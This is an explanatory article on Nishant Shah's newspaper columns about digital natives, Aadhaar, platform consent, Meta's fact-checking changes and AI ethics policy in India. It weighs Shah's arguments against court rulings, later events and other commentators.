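# Nishant Shah's Indian Express columns on algorithms, AI and society

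## The column and its author

Nishant Shah is a scholar of digital cultures, the study of how people live with computers and networks. Shah co-founded the Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation in Bangalore, and in September 2010 began a regular technology column in The Indian Express, an English-language Indian daily. The column's title, "Digital Native", is a common term for someone who grew up with digital technology. Over the next nine years Shah wrote about flash mobs, internet shutdowns, TikTok and Aadhaar, the national identity system that links a 12-digit number to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. Shah still writes for the paper, and the pieces from 2025 and 2026 are about the companies that run social media and build AI.

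An algorithm is a set of steps that a computer follows. Shah is usually interested in algorithms that sort, rank or judge people and what they see, such as the one that orders posts in a Facebook feed. A platform is a privately owned online service, such as Facebook or TikTok, where people meet, publish or trade; the owner writes the rules and picks the algorithms. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other material in response to a request, while a ranking algorithm chooses among things that people have already posted. ChatGPT, which made generative AI familiar, came out in November 2022, so Shah wrote the columns of the 2010s before most readers had come across anything like it.

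### Career

Shah trained mainly in the humanities. The Chinese University of Hong Kong lists a first degree in English and computer science from St. Xavier's College in Ahmedabad, two master's degrees from Pune University (women's studies, and English literature with a specialisation in postcolonial theory) and a doctorate in cultural studies from the Centre for the Study of Culture and Society and Manipal University. This training shows in the columns, where Shah tends to critique the way people talk about a technology, much as a critic would a text, and seldom explains how the technology works.

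Shah was director of research at the Centre for Internet and Society from 2009 to 2014, then professor of the culture and aesthetics of digital media at Leuphana University in Lüneburg, Germany, from 2014 to 2018. Shah also sat on the executive board and ran the graduate school at ArtEZ University of the Arts in the Netherlands from 2016, then directed research there until 2022. In the second half of the 2010s, Shah therefore held posts in Europe while writing the column for Indian readers, often about Indian politics.

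Shah has directed the Digital Narratives Studio at the Chinese University of Hong Kong since 2023. The university lists Shah as an Associate Professor. The Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard institute that studies the internet, where Shah has been a faculty associate since 2020, gives the title as "Professor of Global Media & Culture". On the studio's site, Shah describes the current work as a study of authorship, authority and authenticity as AI and platforms change.

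### When the column ran

The column's start date is uncertain by a week. The Centre for Internet and Society's *Annual Report 2010-11* describes a fortnightly column in the Sunday Eye, the newspaper's weekend magazine, "from 19 September 2010 onwards", and the Centre's *February 2011 Bulletin* (2011) repeats the date. But the earliest column in the annual report's list appeared on 26 September. Either the list omits the first column or the Centre recorded the wrong date. The list has eleven Indian Express columns up to 6 March 2011, most two weeks apart.

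In those months "Digital Natives" was the column's name and subject, but the phrase did not appear in the headlines. It was also absent from the headlines of Shah's *Across Borders* (2012) and *Quarter Life Crisis* (2016), which both ran in the paper. By June 2017 "Digital Native" had become a headline prefix, as in Shah's *Digital Native: On mute, the Voice of the People* (2017), a column about internet shutdowns.

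It is less clear when the column ended. The Centre for Internet and Society's author page lists Shah's ten latest pieces, dated from 28 April to 20 October 2019, or about one every 19 days. Only four have the "Digital Native" prefix, the last of them dated 18 August. The most recent piece on the list, from October, is about facial recognition at airports. The list therefore shows Shah writing for the paper until autumn 2019, but gives no end date for the column.

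Neither institution lists any Indian Express piece from 2020 to 2024, but the Centre's list stops in 2019 and the items on Shah's Berkman Klein profile go back only to January 2024, so the lists don't settle whether Shah wrote any. Shah's recorded work from these years is academic: the book *Really Fake* (2021), written with Alexandra Juhasz, a journal article on internet shutdowns, and a 2024 report on digital technology and elections in nine Asian countries. Shah's journal article *The unbearable oldness of generative artificial intelligence* (2024) comes closest to linking the old columns with the recent ones. It uses two moments from the history of computing to challenge the "breathless rhetoric of newness" around systems like ChatGPT.

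The Berkman Klein profile then lists three Indian Express pieces: one from January 2025 on Meta's decision to drop fact-checking, one from January 2026 on imagining other kinds of AI, and one from May 2026 on Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. None has "Digital Native" in its headline. The newspaper filed Shah's *In the new year, let us imagine new ways to approach AI* (2026) with the columns in its opinion section, whereas the old column ran in the Sunday magazine in 2010. It is safer to treat the three as separate opinion pieces than as a revival of that column.

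### What "digital native" meant

The column's title came out of a research programme that was sceptical of the phrase "digital native". The American education writer Marc Prensky popularised the phrase in 2001, and people generally used it for the generation born after 1980, who were supposedly more at ease with technology than their elders. The Centre for Internet and Society and Hivos, a Dutch development organisation, launched the programme in 2008 under the name "Digital Natives with a Cause?".

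Shah and Abraham (2009) reviewed scholarship, policy papers and press stories from around the world and talked to researchers and activists for the programme's first report, *Digital Natives with a Cause?*. They found many working definitions of "digital native" but no theory. Most writers listed traits that identified a digital native, then used the term to explain those same traits. The evidence came mostly from educated, affluent people in rich Western countries.

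Shah and Abraham's more interesting complaint was about the stories people told with this evidence. In one, young people are different but the world stays the same, so they must be fitted back into it. In another, people meet each new technology with nostalgia, in this case for lost childhood, privacy and innocence. Many writers also treated what young people did online as private fun, which made its politics easy to miss. Shah and Abraham were themselves advocates. They thought young people could change their societies, and they wanted funders and governments to help.

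Two years later Shah (2011), in *In Search of the Other*, described the typical digital native in the literature: young, white, largely male, middle class, English-speaking and always connected. Shah disputed four assumptions behind this description. Digital natives are not always young, since the first of them were by then in their thirties and older people had built the internet. Nobody is born digital, because people learn to use machines from other people. Digital natives do not live wholly online, since people who click "Like" also go to street protests. And a connection alone does not make someone a digital native; for Shah, that takes choice, critical literacy and the ability to change something nearby.

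Governments and aid agencies tended to treat the digital divide as a shortage of cables and handsets. Shah (2011), in *From Digital Natives to Digital Outcasts*, borrowed the term "digital outcast" from the researcher Shafika Isaacs for someone who has access but cannot put it to any use. More infrastructure will not help such people, who are already included on paper.

Besides the literature review, the programme's evidence came from workshops in Taipei, Johannesburg and Santiago in 2010 and 2011, which had 65 participants by the Centre's counts. Shah said the aim was to move from stories about superstars to "everyday" users, yet he also described the people consulted as some of the most strident voices in their regions. Evidence from such a group can show that the standard picture leaves people out, but not what the ordinary user in India or Kenya is like.

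### Did the column keep the sceptical stance?

In the first listed column, *The geek shall inherit the earth* (2010), which Prasad Krishna posted to the Centre's site, Shah promised to demystify the digital native, but he only partly did so. He looked beyond the stereotype to include a taxi driver who has mastered GPS maps and a tea seller who conducts a romance by mobile phone. However, he also described a wave of users who are "Born Digital" and unlike everyone before them, and he credited digital natives with fighting repressive governments in "Iran's Twitter revolution", which is close to portraying them as superstars.

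A month later, Shah redefined the term "digital native" in *Change has come to all of us* (2010). The piece begins with a shopping trip in Amsterdam, during which a young Dutch woman phones her 64-year-old mother to ask where a shop is, and her mother tells her to Google it. Shah admits that the column has so far defined digital natives by age and skill, and calls that a stereotype. The new definition covers anyone whose way of thinking has changed through familiarity with digital technology, including a grandparent on Skype. It fits the research well, but it is so wide that it's hard to say which internet users it excludes.

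In *A Flash of Change* (2011), published on 6 February while protesters filled the streets of Cairo, Shah again describes digital natives as "the young". He credits their networks with orchestrating the Egyptian uprising and declares that "the democratic citizen-driven future is already here". President Hosni Mubarak resigned five days later, which must have seemed to confirm Shah's view. In July 2013 the army removed Mubarak's elected successor, and the government that followed was again authoritarian. The column shows people using networks to gather a crowd, but it does not support Shah's inference about who would hold power afterwards.

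By the later 2010s the question of who counts as a digital native had largely dropped out of the headlines, though the phrase remained in use as a label. The research left a habit of distrusting the usual story about a technology, including the claim that it is wholly new.

### How a column works

In the later columns, Shah tends to start with something from the news, identify a belief about technology that people bring to it, argue the opposite, and end by asking readers or the government to see the matter differently. In *Digital native: Our lonely connected lives* (2018), the news is Britain's appointment of a minister for loneliness, and the belief is that connection brings company. Some columns don't use a news event; *Digital Native: The e-wasteland of our times* (2018) starts from the slogan "Digitise Everything".

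Shah's *Digital Native: How free is the internet?* (2019) has all the parts, though not in the usual order. It opens with the promise that the internet lets people converse, create and organise across old boundaries. Shah then writes that the same freedom has given users filter bubbles (feeds that mostly repeat what they already believe), troll armies and lynch mobs, and has exposed them to authoritarian governments and to companies that watch them. The third paragraph covers the news event in a single sentence, about people on Twitter who had been asking for different food delivery workers because the ones they had were of another religion.

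Shah distinguishes two kinds of internet freedom. "Freedoms to" are freedoms to do particular things online, such as posting, sharing and buying, and people abuse them. "Freedoms of" are the basic rights underneath, among them speech, dignity and self-determination. Shah concedes that stories of abuse make a clampdown tempting, but he argues that a government that sets out to restrict the actions can end up restricting the rights. His examples include companies that remove posts without due process and bloggers arrested over political protest. He closes with an appeal to readers in general, in which he names no bill, minister or company.

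The distinction is useful for criticising blunt measures. If the authorities cut off a whole service to stop some hateful messages, everyone else on it loses the ability to speak, and one can object to that without defending the messages. The distinction is less reliable for narrower measures. Posting an opinion is both an action and an exercise of free speech, so a rule against hate speech affects both kinds of freedom, and Shah offers no test for when such a rule goes too far. The column's examples also support different conclusions, since the harms it lists include leaked personal information and data sold without consent, for which the obvious remedy is more regulation of companies. In the last line, Shah warns only against "authoritarian control", which leaves open how much control a democracy may exercise. Shah leans instead towards regulation in the recent pieces. According to the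 Berkman Klein Center, the January 2025 article on Meta calls for more accountability and governance of large corporations.

### What the columns can support

The August 2019 column is about 700 words long, enough for one distinction and a handful of examples. Shah cites no study for the claim about filter bubbles and gives no figures for removed posts or arrested bloggers, though few readers of a Sunday magazine would expect them. The column is reliable evidence of what Shah thought at the time, and anyone can check its reasoning, but it doesn't establish how common the harms are or whether the internet caused them. Shah has also written longer academic articles on some of the same subjects. The Chinese University of Hong Kong lists a 2015 law review article on identity and identification, and the 2021 article on internet shutdowns came four years after the column on that subject.

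Readers can check more of the argument in the 2010s columns than in the recent ones, because the Centre's online archive reproduces many of the older columns in full. The archive often gives separate dates for publication and posting, which can be days apart. Shah's *Why I'm not going to tell you about the dangers of apps like FaceApp* (2019) ran on 28 July and went up on the Centre's site on 31 July. For the 2025 and 2026 pieces, the Berkman Klein Center publishes the headline, a summary and at most a short quotation. From the January 2026 piece, for instance, it quotes Shah's conclusion about a "collective reimagination of the future" that would open up "the possibility of other AIs", but not the reasoning that led to it.

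## Surveillance, consent and the power of platforms

In early 2017 the Indian government was tying Aadhaar numbers to taxes. Shah began his column of 2 April, "You can check out, you can never leave", with the familiar arguments for and against this. Supporters thought a transparent digital system would cut waste in government. Opponents did not trust the state with so much information without oversight by Parliament and the courts. Shah declined to choose and thought both sides had missed something, though he admitted to fearing what an authoritarian government might do with such tools.

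### What Shah argued about Aadhaar

The argument goes roughly like this:

- People take a digital network to be a picture of something that already exists. Facebook shows your friends, LinkedIn shows your working life, and Aadhaar shows how the government identifies people.
- This is wrong about Facebook, where a stranger who likes the same band now counts as a friend. It is also wrong about LinkedIn, where people go to look for their next job as well as to describe the present one. Both networks change what they seem to describe.
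- Aadhaar is a network of the same kind. It looks like a record of an identity you already have, but it creates a new system in which you must find a place.
- Leaving that system carries severe penalties. So Aadhaar defines the person, and is not something that a person defines and opts into.
- Such a change isn't bad in itself, but hiding it is, because the most vulnerable people suffer most from it. A government that claims only to be describing its citizens can also escape responsibility for changing their lives without consulting them.

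Shah's comparison of Aadhaar with Facebook is the weak step in the argument. Facebook changed people's habits by being popular, and people can close their accounts without losing a pension. Aadhaar is hard to leave because the state penalises leaving, and that would be true even if Aadhaar had no effect on how people see themselves. "Defines you" could mean that Aadhaar changes who you are, or that it determines what you can claim from the state. Shah seems to mean both. The second claim is easier to check and has held up better.

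Shah also wrote that the question was not about the right to privacy, which looks like a misjudgement. In August 2017 the Supreme Court held that the constitution guarantees a fundamental right to privacy, and privacy became central to the legal fight over Aadhaar.

### Identity and identification

Shah had made a more careful version of the argument in a 2015 law review article, which distinguished identity, or who a person is, from identification, the process by which a system recognises that person from a record. When people enrol in Aadhaar, they give their name, date of birth, gender, address and biometric data, which the authority stores in a central database. When they later claim a benefit, a device sends a fingerprint or iris scan to the database, which returns a yes or a no. This is only identification, but the government also offered Aadhaar as an identity for people who had no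 papers. Shah complained that officials had used the two words interchangeably since 2009, so that a successful match came to stand for the person.

Justice D.Y. Chandrachud discusses the article over several paragraphs of his 2018 Supreme Court dissent on Aadhaar and quotes a long passage from it (Supreme Court Observer, 2021). In a foreword to *Overload, Creep, Excess* (Shah, Rajadhyaksha and Hasan, 2022), the lawyer Chinmayi Arun also reports that the dissent cited Shah's work. Chandrachud himself writes that identity is "a statement of who an individual is", while identification is "a matter of proof". He adds that identity includes a right not to be identified, and that government by database has "flipped" this, so that identifiers become the only form of identity left.

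The citation was therefore substantive, but it was a small part of a 480-page opinion, and the other four of the five judges ruled the opposite way.

In the quoted passage, Shah wrote that people enrolling in Aadhaar need no proof of the name or address they give. Shortly afterwards, Chandrachud describes the 2016 enrolment regulations, which list eighteen acceptable proofs of identity and thirty-three of address, and allow an introducer or head of family to vouch for anyone who has none. The regulations are newer than Shah's 2015 article, so they don't show that he was wrong when he wrote it, but by 2018 his claim no longer matched the rules. Practice may be looser than the rules. In October 2026 a government minister, Rajiv Ranjan Singh, complained that anyone could get a card made for anybody within five minutes, according to Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare*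 (2026).

### The case for Aadhaar

Chandrachud sets out the government's strong case at length. Before Aadhaar, India had many separate ways of identifying people, and someone with no papers could get nothing from any of them. Migrant labourers and nomadic groups, who often have no fixed address, were especially likely to miss out. Other people invented identities and collected several benefits. Since the money is limited, every impostor takes something from someone entitled to it.

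Aadhaar compares each new applicant's details with those of everyone already enrolled, so that nobody should get two numbers. One argument for a strict check is that the poor gain most from it. The Pathways Commission's *Lessons from Aadhaar* (2019) extends the case to other countries, noting that 55% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had no official identification, although 67% had a mobile phone subscription, and that official identity can give people access to banking, voting and legal action.

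The Supreme Court's majority largely accepted this. Justice A.K. Sikri wrote that Aadhaar empowers marginalised people by giving them an identity, Scroll.in reported on the day of the judgment. The court upheld the scheme but restricted its use by private companies, according to ThePrint's *Our privacy can’t be stripped for right to life*. It later dismissed a set of petitions to review the judgment, according to the Supreme Court Observer.

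In *The 11 year legacy of digital India*, Krishnan (2026) reports more than 1.44 billion Aadhaar identities and 51.5 trillion rupees paid directly to citizens, and says the system has "effectively eliminated leakage". Those figures count against Shah's remark in 2019 that Aadhaar "did not necessarily build a public infrastructure for banking". They don't establish the claim about leakage, though, because total payments don't show how much money used to go missing. A fingerprint check also stops only one kind of fraud, claiming benefits in someone else's name. It can't stop an official from leaving an eligible family off the list, or a shopkeeper from handing over less grain than the record shows.

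Chandrachud replied to the majority that the state should not have to take away one right to provide another. The Hindu reports him asking why the poor can have dignity only by giving up autonomy and data protection. The petitioners wanted people to be able to choose which document to use. The political theorist Pratap Bhanu Mehta admired the dissent but doubted that choice would settle much. The Beacon reports his argument that Aadhaar could still come in by the back door if people may pick between it, a ration card and a driving licence. Once most people have freely picked the same card, offices can stop accepting the others, leaving people with no choice.

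### Can anyone opt out?

Enrolment in Aadhaar was never quite voluntary. Khera (2019) writes that the authority began issuing numbers in September 2010 with no legal framework. Enrolment grew quickly because private agencies had incentives to sign people up and because people expected Aadhaar to become compulsory for welfare. More than 800 million people had enrolled by 2015. Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in 2016, after most of the people it covered had already given their data. The Act lets people choose whether to have a number, but allows the government to require one from anyone seeking a centrally funded benefit.

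The demands have kept growing, and since 1 October 2026 people have needed Aadhaar biometric authentication to get subsidised cooking gas refills. As the headline of Burt (2026) puts it, the "Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory". Households can avoid the rule by paying full price, but only if they can afford it.

Other rules allow exceptions. In October 2026 the social justice ministry made Aadhaar a condition of a scholarship for children under the PM CARES scheme, but added that no child would lose the money for lack of a number or because of a failed match. Staff must check other documents instead, according to The Indian Awaaz's *Govt makes Aadhaar mandatory for Children Scheme of PM CARES* (2026). A day earlier, Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026) had reported on a notification from the same ministry under a headline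 that means "benefits even without Aadhaar". Both descriptions can be fair, because Aadhaar is the normal route and the exception works only if the clerk knows about it and is willing to use it.

It is harder to say how many people the system shuts out. In Maharashtra, 550,000 school students had out-of-date Aadhaar records in July 2026. *Maharashtra students who haven't updated Aadhaar IDs won't lose benefits* (Mishra, 2026) reports the state education minister's statement that none of them was losing benefits and that special camps were updating the records. This is an assurance from the person responsible, and it doesn't show how many students were paid. The case does illustrate a point Nafis Hasan makes in *Overload, Creep, Excess*, which, in Arun's summary, is that the government's choices of technology leave citizens with the work of making sure their records are correct.

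Singh, the minister who complained about five-minute cards, first said that Aadhaar would no longer be the basis for government schemes and that officials would use biometrics and the voter ID number instead. After a backlash, he said that the voter ID would be used in addition to Aadhaar. Governance Now reports that no formal order had followed by 16 November. The timing was bad because a revision of the electoral rolls had removed about 130 million names, many of them belonging to Muslims, women and the poor. If the plan goes ahead, people removed from the rolls could also lose their pensions.

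Shah feared that one number would define the citizen, but a minister thought the number too unreliable to identify anyone. The result is much the same for the person at the counter, because somebody else decides what counts as proof. "You can never leave" is close to the truth for people who depend on subsidies.

### TikTok, FaceApp and the airport

People face much less pressure to say yes in the 2019 columns on private technology. Consent can be split into two parts. A person should be able to find out what they are agreeing to, and should be able to refuse without losing something they need.

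When TikTok was back in the news in May 2019, after a high court ban and the app's return, Shah was more interested in how it chose videos. Facebook showed users posts from people they had connected with, while TikTok's algorithms picked 15-second clips by strangers and learned from how each user watched and searched. Users got endless entertainment without first building a circle of friends, and in return the company got their personal data, their time and, Shah thought, some influence over their taste. He called TikTok "the reverse Spotify" because its playlist shapes what users like instead of reflecting it.

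Shah gives no evidence for the claim about taste, which would be difficult to test because an app could produce the same feed by learning what users like or by shaping it. He was right about the design. He accepted that TikTok might be a fad but thought the shift from friends to algorithms would matter more than the app, and Instagram and YouTube have since built similar feeds. Anyone could refuse TikTok by deleting it, but users who wanted to keep it lost that choice when the Indian government banned it again in June 2020.

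FaceApp, which used AI to show people what they might look like when old, went viral that July. In exchange for a joke to share, users gave the company a photograph and a remarkably broad licence, which i-D's *is it safe to use faceapp?* quoted as "perpetual, irrevocable, nonexclusive, royalty-free, worldwide". Users could request deletion only by going through the settings to "report a bug" and typing "privacy" in the subject line, Fortune (2019) explained. The company said its support team was "overloaded".

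Shah refused to criticise people for using FaceApp. He wrote that companies throughout the social web sell people's data "without knowledge, but with consent", and that critics who mocked FaceApp's users did so on Facebook and Twitter, from phones running Apple's or Google's software. He had changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, since 2017. In April of that year, two weeks after the Aadhaar column, he wrote about a Facebook app that matched users with celebrity lookalikes, and ended by advising readers to be more careful about the permissions they gave. By 2019 he was asking for collective accountability from the companies instead.

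I think the later view is better, but Shah overstates it when he tells readers to use FaceApp or not, because "It doesn't matter". Refusing keeps your photograph off one company's servers, unless a friend uploads it, and Shah mentions that people were ageing photos of their friends and families too. But refusing can't change the next app's terms.

In *Facial recognition at airports promises convenience in exchange for surveillance*, Shah (2019) describes an airline's desk manager inviting him to try a new programme for frequent flyers. Cameras will recognise his face when he arrives and track him until he is on the plane, and he will need no boarding pass and join no verification queue. Shah is tempted, because he travels a lot on a passport that "is not easily welcome everywhere" and would be glad of less scrutiny. So the people who are treated worst in ordinary checks may have the most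 to gain from signing up.

Then the manager produces a two-page consent form in tiny print. Shah asks how the system works and gets a string of terms such as "machine learning" and "data-driven". He asks who will collect the data, how they will store it and whether he can see how they use it. The manager points back at the form. Shah leaves it unsigned and walks to his flight.

By his own estimate, he would have gained a few hours a year in exchange for a record of his face and movements, to be used for purposes that nobody at the desk could explain. He could refuse and lose almost nothing, but he could not give informed consent, because even a persistent customer could not find out what the form meant. With Aadhaar the problem is reversed, since a claimant may understand what the fingerprint is for and still be unable to refuse.

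Shah worries more about what happens when such systems spread beyond the airport. Checks that silently approve people can also silently work against anyone who becomes "deviant, unintelligible, or undesirable". They can also fail without anyone intending harm. Redmon, a critic of American airport face scans cited in The Regulatory Review's *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns*, notes that the US agency in charge has not disclosed how accurate the scans are by race, gender or age. Even a small error rate could produce thousands of false matches a day across hundreds of airports.

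India opened its own system, DigiYatra, at three airports in December 2022. At the launch, passengers registered on a phone app with a selfie and an Aadhaar check, added their boarding pass, and went through the gates by facing a camera. The government presented it as optional, and passengers could still use the ordinary queue, much as Shah had. Using DigiYatra meant relying on Aadhaar, which Shah had written about in 2017. Whether declining stays easy depends largely on how well airports staff the ordinary queue.

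### Facebook's currency and Meta's fact-checkers

Shah had already connected Aadhaar with Facebook. In *Facebook sees its salvation with its cryptocurrency Libra* (Shah, 2019), he recalls an early consultation at which Nandan Nilekani, who led the Aadhaar project, joked that its single login was the "Facebook of government services". By 2019, Facebook was planning a currency, Libra, and promoting it much as officials had promoted Aadhaar, as a way to bring poor people into the financial system.

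Facebook's reasons had substance. In a statement quoted in MacroScan's *Lurking Dangers*, the company said that almost half the world's adults had no active bank account and that migrants lost $25 billion a year to remittance fees. Shah objected that Facebook would own the solution, and that a newly banked person's first financial identity would be a Facebook account. In his account, the company would bring people online through its Internet.org project, steer them to the sites it let them use free, collect their data, and then sell them things in its own money.

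The best part of the argument is that each step in that sequence gives the company more control over the next. But Libra never launched. Regulators in several countries objected, partners left, and the project, by then renamed Diem, sold its assets in 2022. Shah had described "complete Black Mirror control of our digital lives" and did not mention that governments might block the project. Governments guard their control of money more closely than their control of public debate, so Libra's failure offers only limited reassurance about the rest of Facebook's power.

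In January 2025 the company, now called Meta, used some of that power when it announced that it would replace its US fact-checking programme, in which independent organisations assessed posts, with Community Notes. It also cut back content moderation. According to Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark*, Meta said it would stop scanning most new posts for violations and rely more on reports from users. The two changes are separate, because Community Notes replaces only the fact-checkers, who add information to doubtful claims, and not the moderators and software that can remove threats or hate speech.

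To create a note, a user who has signed up as a contributor writes a short piece of context for a post that seems misleading. Other contributors rate whether the note is helpful, and it appears publicly if it gets enough support, according to the exam-coaching firm Vajiram and Ravi. Meta modelled the system on the one at X, where, in its words, "people across a diverse range of perspectives decide" (quoted by Pradeep in *How Community Notes works and why it really doesn’t*). The idea is that agreement between people who usually disagree is better evidence than a large number of votes from one side. However, a false post can spread while contributors are still rating the note, and they may never agree on the most divisive subjects.

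To explain the change, Meta said in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *Meta embraces community notes* (2025) that experts have their own biases, which affected what they chose to check. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that fact-checkers had "destroyed more trust than they've created", as quoted in Prospect (2025). He was also frustrated by high error rates in the automated moderation systems. Platformer says Meta also wanted to please the incoming Trump administration, a motive the company did not give.

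The Berkman Klein Center's *Mark Zuckerberg’s gamble and the risks of privatising digital public spaces* quotes a passage in which Shah defends the "mix of human and algorithmic detection, flagging, scrutiny, resolution, and oversight" that had grown up to limit harmful speech. He saw the loss of this oversight as dangerous. His view of algorithms is more favourable here than in the TikTok column, where software that nobody could inspect determined what people saw. He now treats similar software as part of a safeguard, provided that people work alongside it.

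How much was lost is debatable. Iyer, in *Meta ends fact-checking, but that’s not the issue*, says that fact-checking was always too limited to affect online discussion much, and cites an estimate of only 302 fact-checks in January 2020. Iyer thinks critics should look at product design instead. If Iyer is right, Shah's warning applies better to the cuts in moderation than to the end of fact-checking, which drew most of the headlines.

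The old arrangement was also less independent than it looked. Meta's programme had paid for much of the work of Indian fact-checkers, who stood to lose revenue and reach if the company ended it in India too, according to The India Forum's *With Meta Pulling the Plug, are Indian Fact-Checkers at Risk?* (2025). Facebook was already private, as was the money behind much of its oversight, although the headline on Shah's column refers to "privatising" digital public spaces. Because a company can cancel a safeguard it pays for, Shah's call for outside accountability is more persuasive than his defence of the system Meta dropped.

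## Human choices and the claim that AI is inevitable

Holding a company responsible for a technology makes sense only if someone could have built or run it differently. Well before ChatGPT, Shah was arguing that people direct technology. In "The Dream of the Cyborg", a January 2017 column, he asked readers to look around for anything purely digital, with no connection to people or society, and expected them to find nothing. Even algorithms that "seem to be independent", he wrote, "still implement human visions". If so, it is false that AI is inevitable, meaning that it could only have developed in its present form and so society can only adapt to it.

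Three months earlier, Shah had criticised the hype about digital technology. Technology enthusiasts used to joke that Bluetooth makes everything better, and he found people saying much the same about anything digital, from shower gel to government. He thought the word "digital" hid a loss of interest in the people at the end of the network, whom the new schemes treated as names to enrol and data to harvest.

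### Modi's remark and the "AI Manifesto"

In February 2018 Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened an AI research institute in Kalina, a suburb of Mumbai. The speech was mostly familiar talk of local jobs and more digitisation, but one sentence stood out for Shah: "It is our intention that will determine outcomes of AI". Modi used it to argue that AI should reduce the differences in Indian society. In "AI Manifesto", his column of 25 February, Shah called this a "lucid recognition" that people lead AI. He was surprised to hear Modi express caution when governments, including India's, were investing so eagerly.

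Shah then lists what AI had done over the previous decade. Image recognition software had tagged non-white faces as animals, and governments had used it to pick protesters out of crowds. Predictive software for smart cities had favoured powerful communities and affected property prices along lines of segregation. Siri and Alexa had struggled with non-standard accents. Hackers had used smart fridges and televisions to get into networks. AI had set off stock market crashes and made the price of Bitcoin more volatile. Shah gives no names, dates or sources for these claims.

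Despite such evidence, he writes, "Elon Muskian techno-futurism holds sway", meaning the habit of treating AI as a purely technical development. Musk is an odd person to name it after, since in 2017 he called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and asked American state governors to regulate it early. Still, people who expect AI to fix everything and people who expect it to escape all control may both make the assumption Shah dislikes, that human choices matter little.

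The column confuses the claim that people shape AI with the claim that good intentions will make AI good, which is closer to what Modi said. Shah's examples support the first claim and mostly count against the second. In 2015 Google's photo app labelled a picture of two Black people "gorillas". Nobody at Google had wanted this, but human choices still caused the error, because Google's staff decided which photographs to train the software on and how to test it. In a market crash, every trading program may do what its owner intended, and the damage comes from all of them selling at once. Bad intentions best explain the harm in the case of the protesters.

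After applauding Modi, Shah asks why the government has not tried to "walk this talk". He wants an ethical code and a public manifesto for what AI can and cannot do, both backed by money and thought, and he wants ethics and social justice to count for as much as innovation hubs. This is a better conclusion than his praise for Modi would suggest, because a code can require engineers to look for errors they never meant to make.

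### Was there a "vacuum" in India?

Shah wrote that Japan, China and Singapore were already working on the ethics of AI, while in India there was a "vacuum" in "these critical public conversations". But Indians had already been discussing AI. In August 2016 the Carnegie Endowment (2016), a think tank, published a paper on India that called for new models of education suited to an AI economy and for treating machine intelligence as part of national security. It also recommended that the government use AI to detect tax fraud and choose who should receive benefits. That December Mohan (2016) argued in *Raja-Mandala*, also published in The Indian Express, that India should invest in AI and prepare for its negative effects. In June 2017 Business Today ran a cover story on how many Indian jobs automation would destroy, with estimates ranging from catastrophic to much milder.

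Most of this was about jobs, skills and security. Shah asked about ethics, and his column mentions jobs only as a theme of Modi's speech.

The government had also started work on AI policy. The commerce ministry appointed a task force on AI in August 2017, and its report came out in March 2018, a few weeks after the column. On 1 February 2018 the finance minister asked NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, to lead a national AI programme. NITI Aayog's strategy, released in June, discussed fairness, transparency, privacy and security, and proposed ethics councils at new research centres.

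Shah's word "vacuum" was too strong for public debate and policy, but roughly right for ethics, since India had no published framework when he wrote. He also overrated the other countries in his comparison. He credited Singapore with standards that "ensure" nobody can use AI for rogue purposes, but Singapore did not release its first model framework for AI governance until January 2019, and it was voluntary. He cited Aadhaar as a system whose effects on privacy got very little attention, although the Supreme Court had begun its final hearings on it a month earlier.

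India's next steps are a fair test of how much a code can achieve. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) drew on seventeen interviews and many discussions with officials, executives, lawyers and scholars, and found that the government kept changing its mind. In April 2023 the government told Parliament it was not considering an AI law. At about the same time, the electronics ministry published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that mentioned regulating high-risk AI systems. In March 2024 the government suddenly told companies to get permission before releasing certain models in India. After sharp criticism, it withdrew the order and issued a milder one.

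Mohanty and Sahu also found broad agreement, including among most of the activists and academics they consulted, that India did not need a comprehensive AI law for the time being. The people they consulted disagreed about whether companies could regulate themselves. One scholar dismissed voluntary commitments because they "merely outlined a set of principles". An activist thought the government's use of AI was the urgent problem, because it was more likely to affect people's legal rights.

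The electronics ministry issued AI governance guidelines in November 2025. They cover responsible AI, risk-based oversight and protection against harm, but are not binding, according to Global Voices' *India’s race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026). A bill proposed in 2025 would add an ethics committee. According to a critique on the legal site SCC Online, the guidelines barely explain why India should rely on existing laws.

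India now has something close to the manifesto Shah asked for, but one of his examples has recurred. Global Voices reports that some of India's most marginalised communities have to deal with facial recognition that works badly in poor light, on cheap phones and on darker skin. This flaw was well known before the rollout, and a statement of principles does little about such a flaw unless somebody has the power to stop the rollout.

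### Is AI too large to influence?

Four months after praising Modi, Shah seemed to take the other side. In "The bigger picture", he recalls landing in India at night with two phones, a tablet and a laptop that were almost useless for four hours because he had no working SIM card or wifi. He concludes that people can secure their own devices, but that the large networks behind them are "completely out of our control", and that the best anyone can do is hope. In August, after years of worrying about surveillance, he tried a Google Home assistant. In "Playing God", he says he found it uncanny that the assistant "picks up ordinary tasks and trains me to do them through it". So even if people shape AI, it also changes their habits, sometimes in ways they didn't intend.

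These columns are compatible with "AI Manifesto" if the "our" in Modi's phrase "our intention" refers to different people. A stranded passenger cannot change a telephone network, but a regulator can. Neither Modi's phrase nor Shah's praise for it makes this distinction.

Shah returned to the problem in January 2024 in *Protecting the individual from the AI*, written for The New Indian Express, a separate newspaper from The Indian Express. He accepts that AI systems can be opaque and hard to control, but denies that this is a reason to give up on aligning them with human values. He argues that people who believe AI is too large to influence sink into "doom, gloom, and despair" and leave the future to "the select few who know and can control these Franken-monsters". He proposes "Human-Centered AI" instead, arguing that people need a strong sense of what makes them human, or they will let predictive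 systems define it for them.

Shah offers "three different ways to put the 'I' back into AI", but the Chinese University of Hong Kong left them out of the extract it republished. The argument in the extract shows that fatalism about AI suits the people who run AI companies, but not that it is wrong, because a belief can be both discouraging and true. Showing that it is wrong requires cases of outsiders changing what AI companies do. India provided a mixed example two months later, when a single government order alarmed the whole industry but the government then had to withdraw it.

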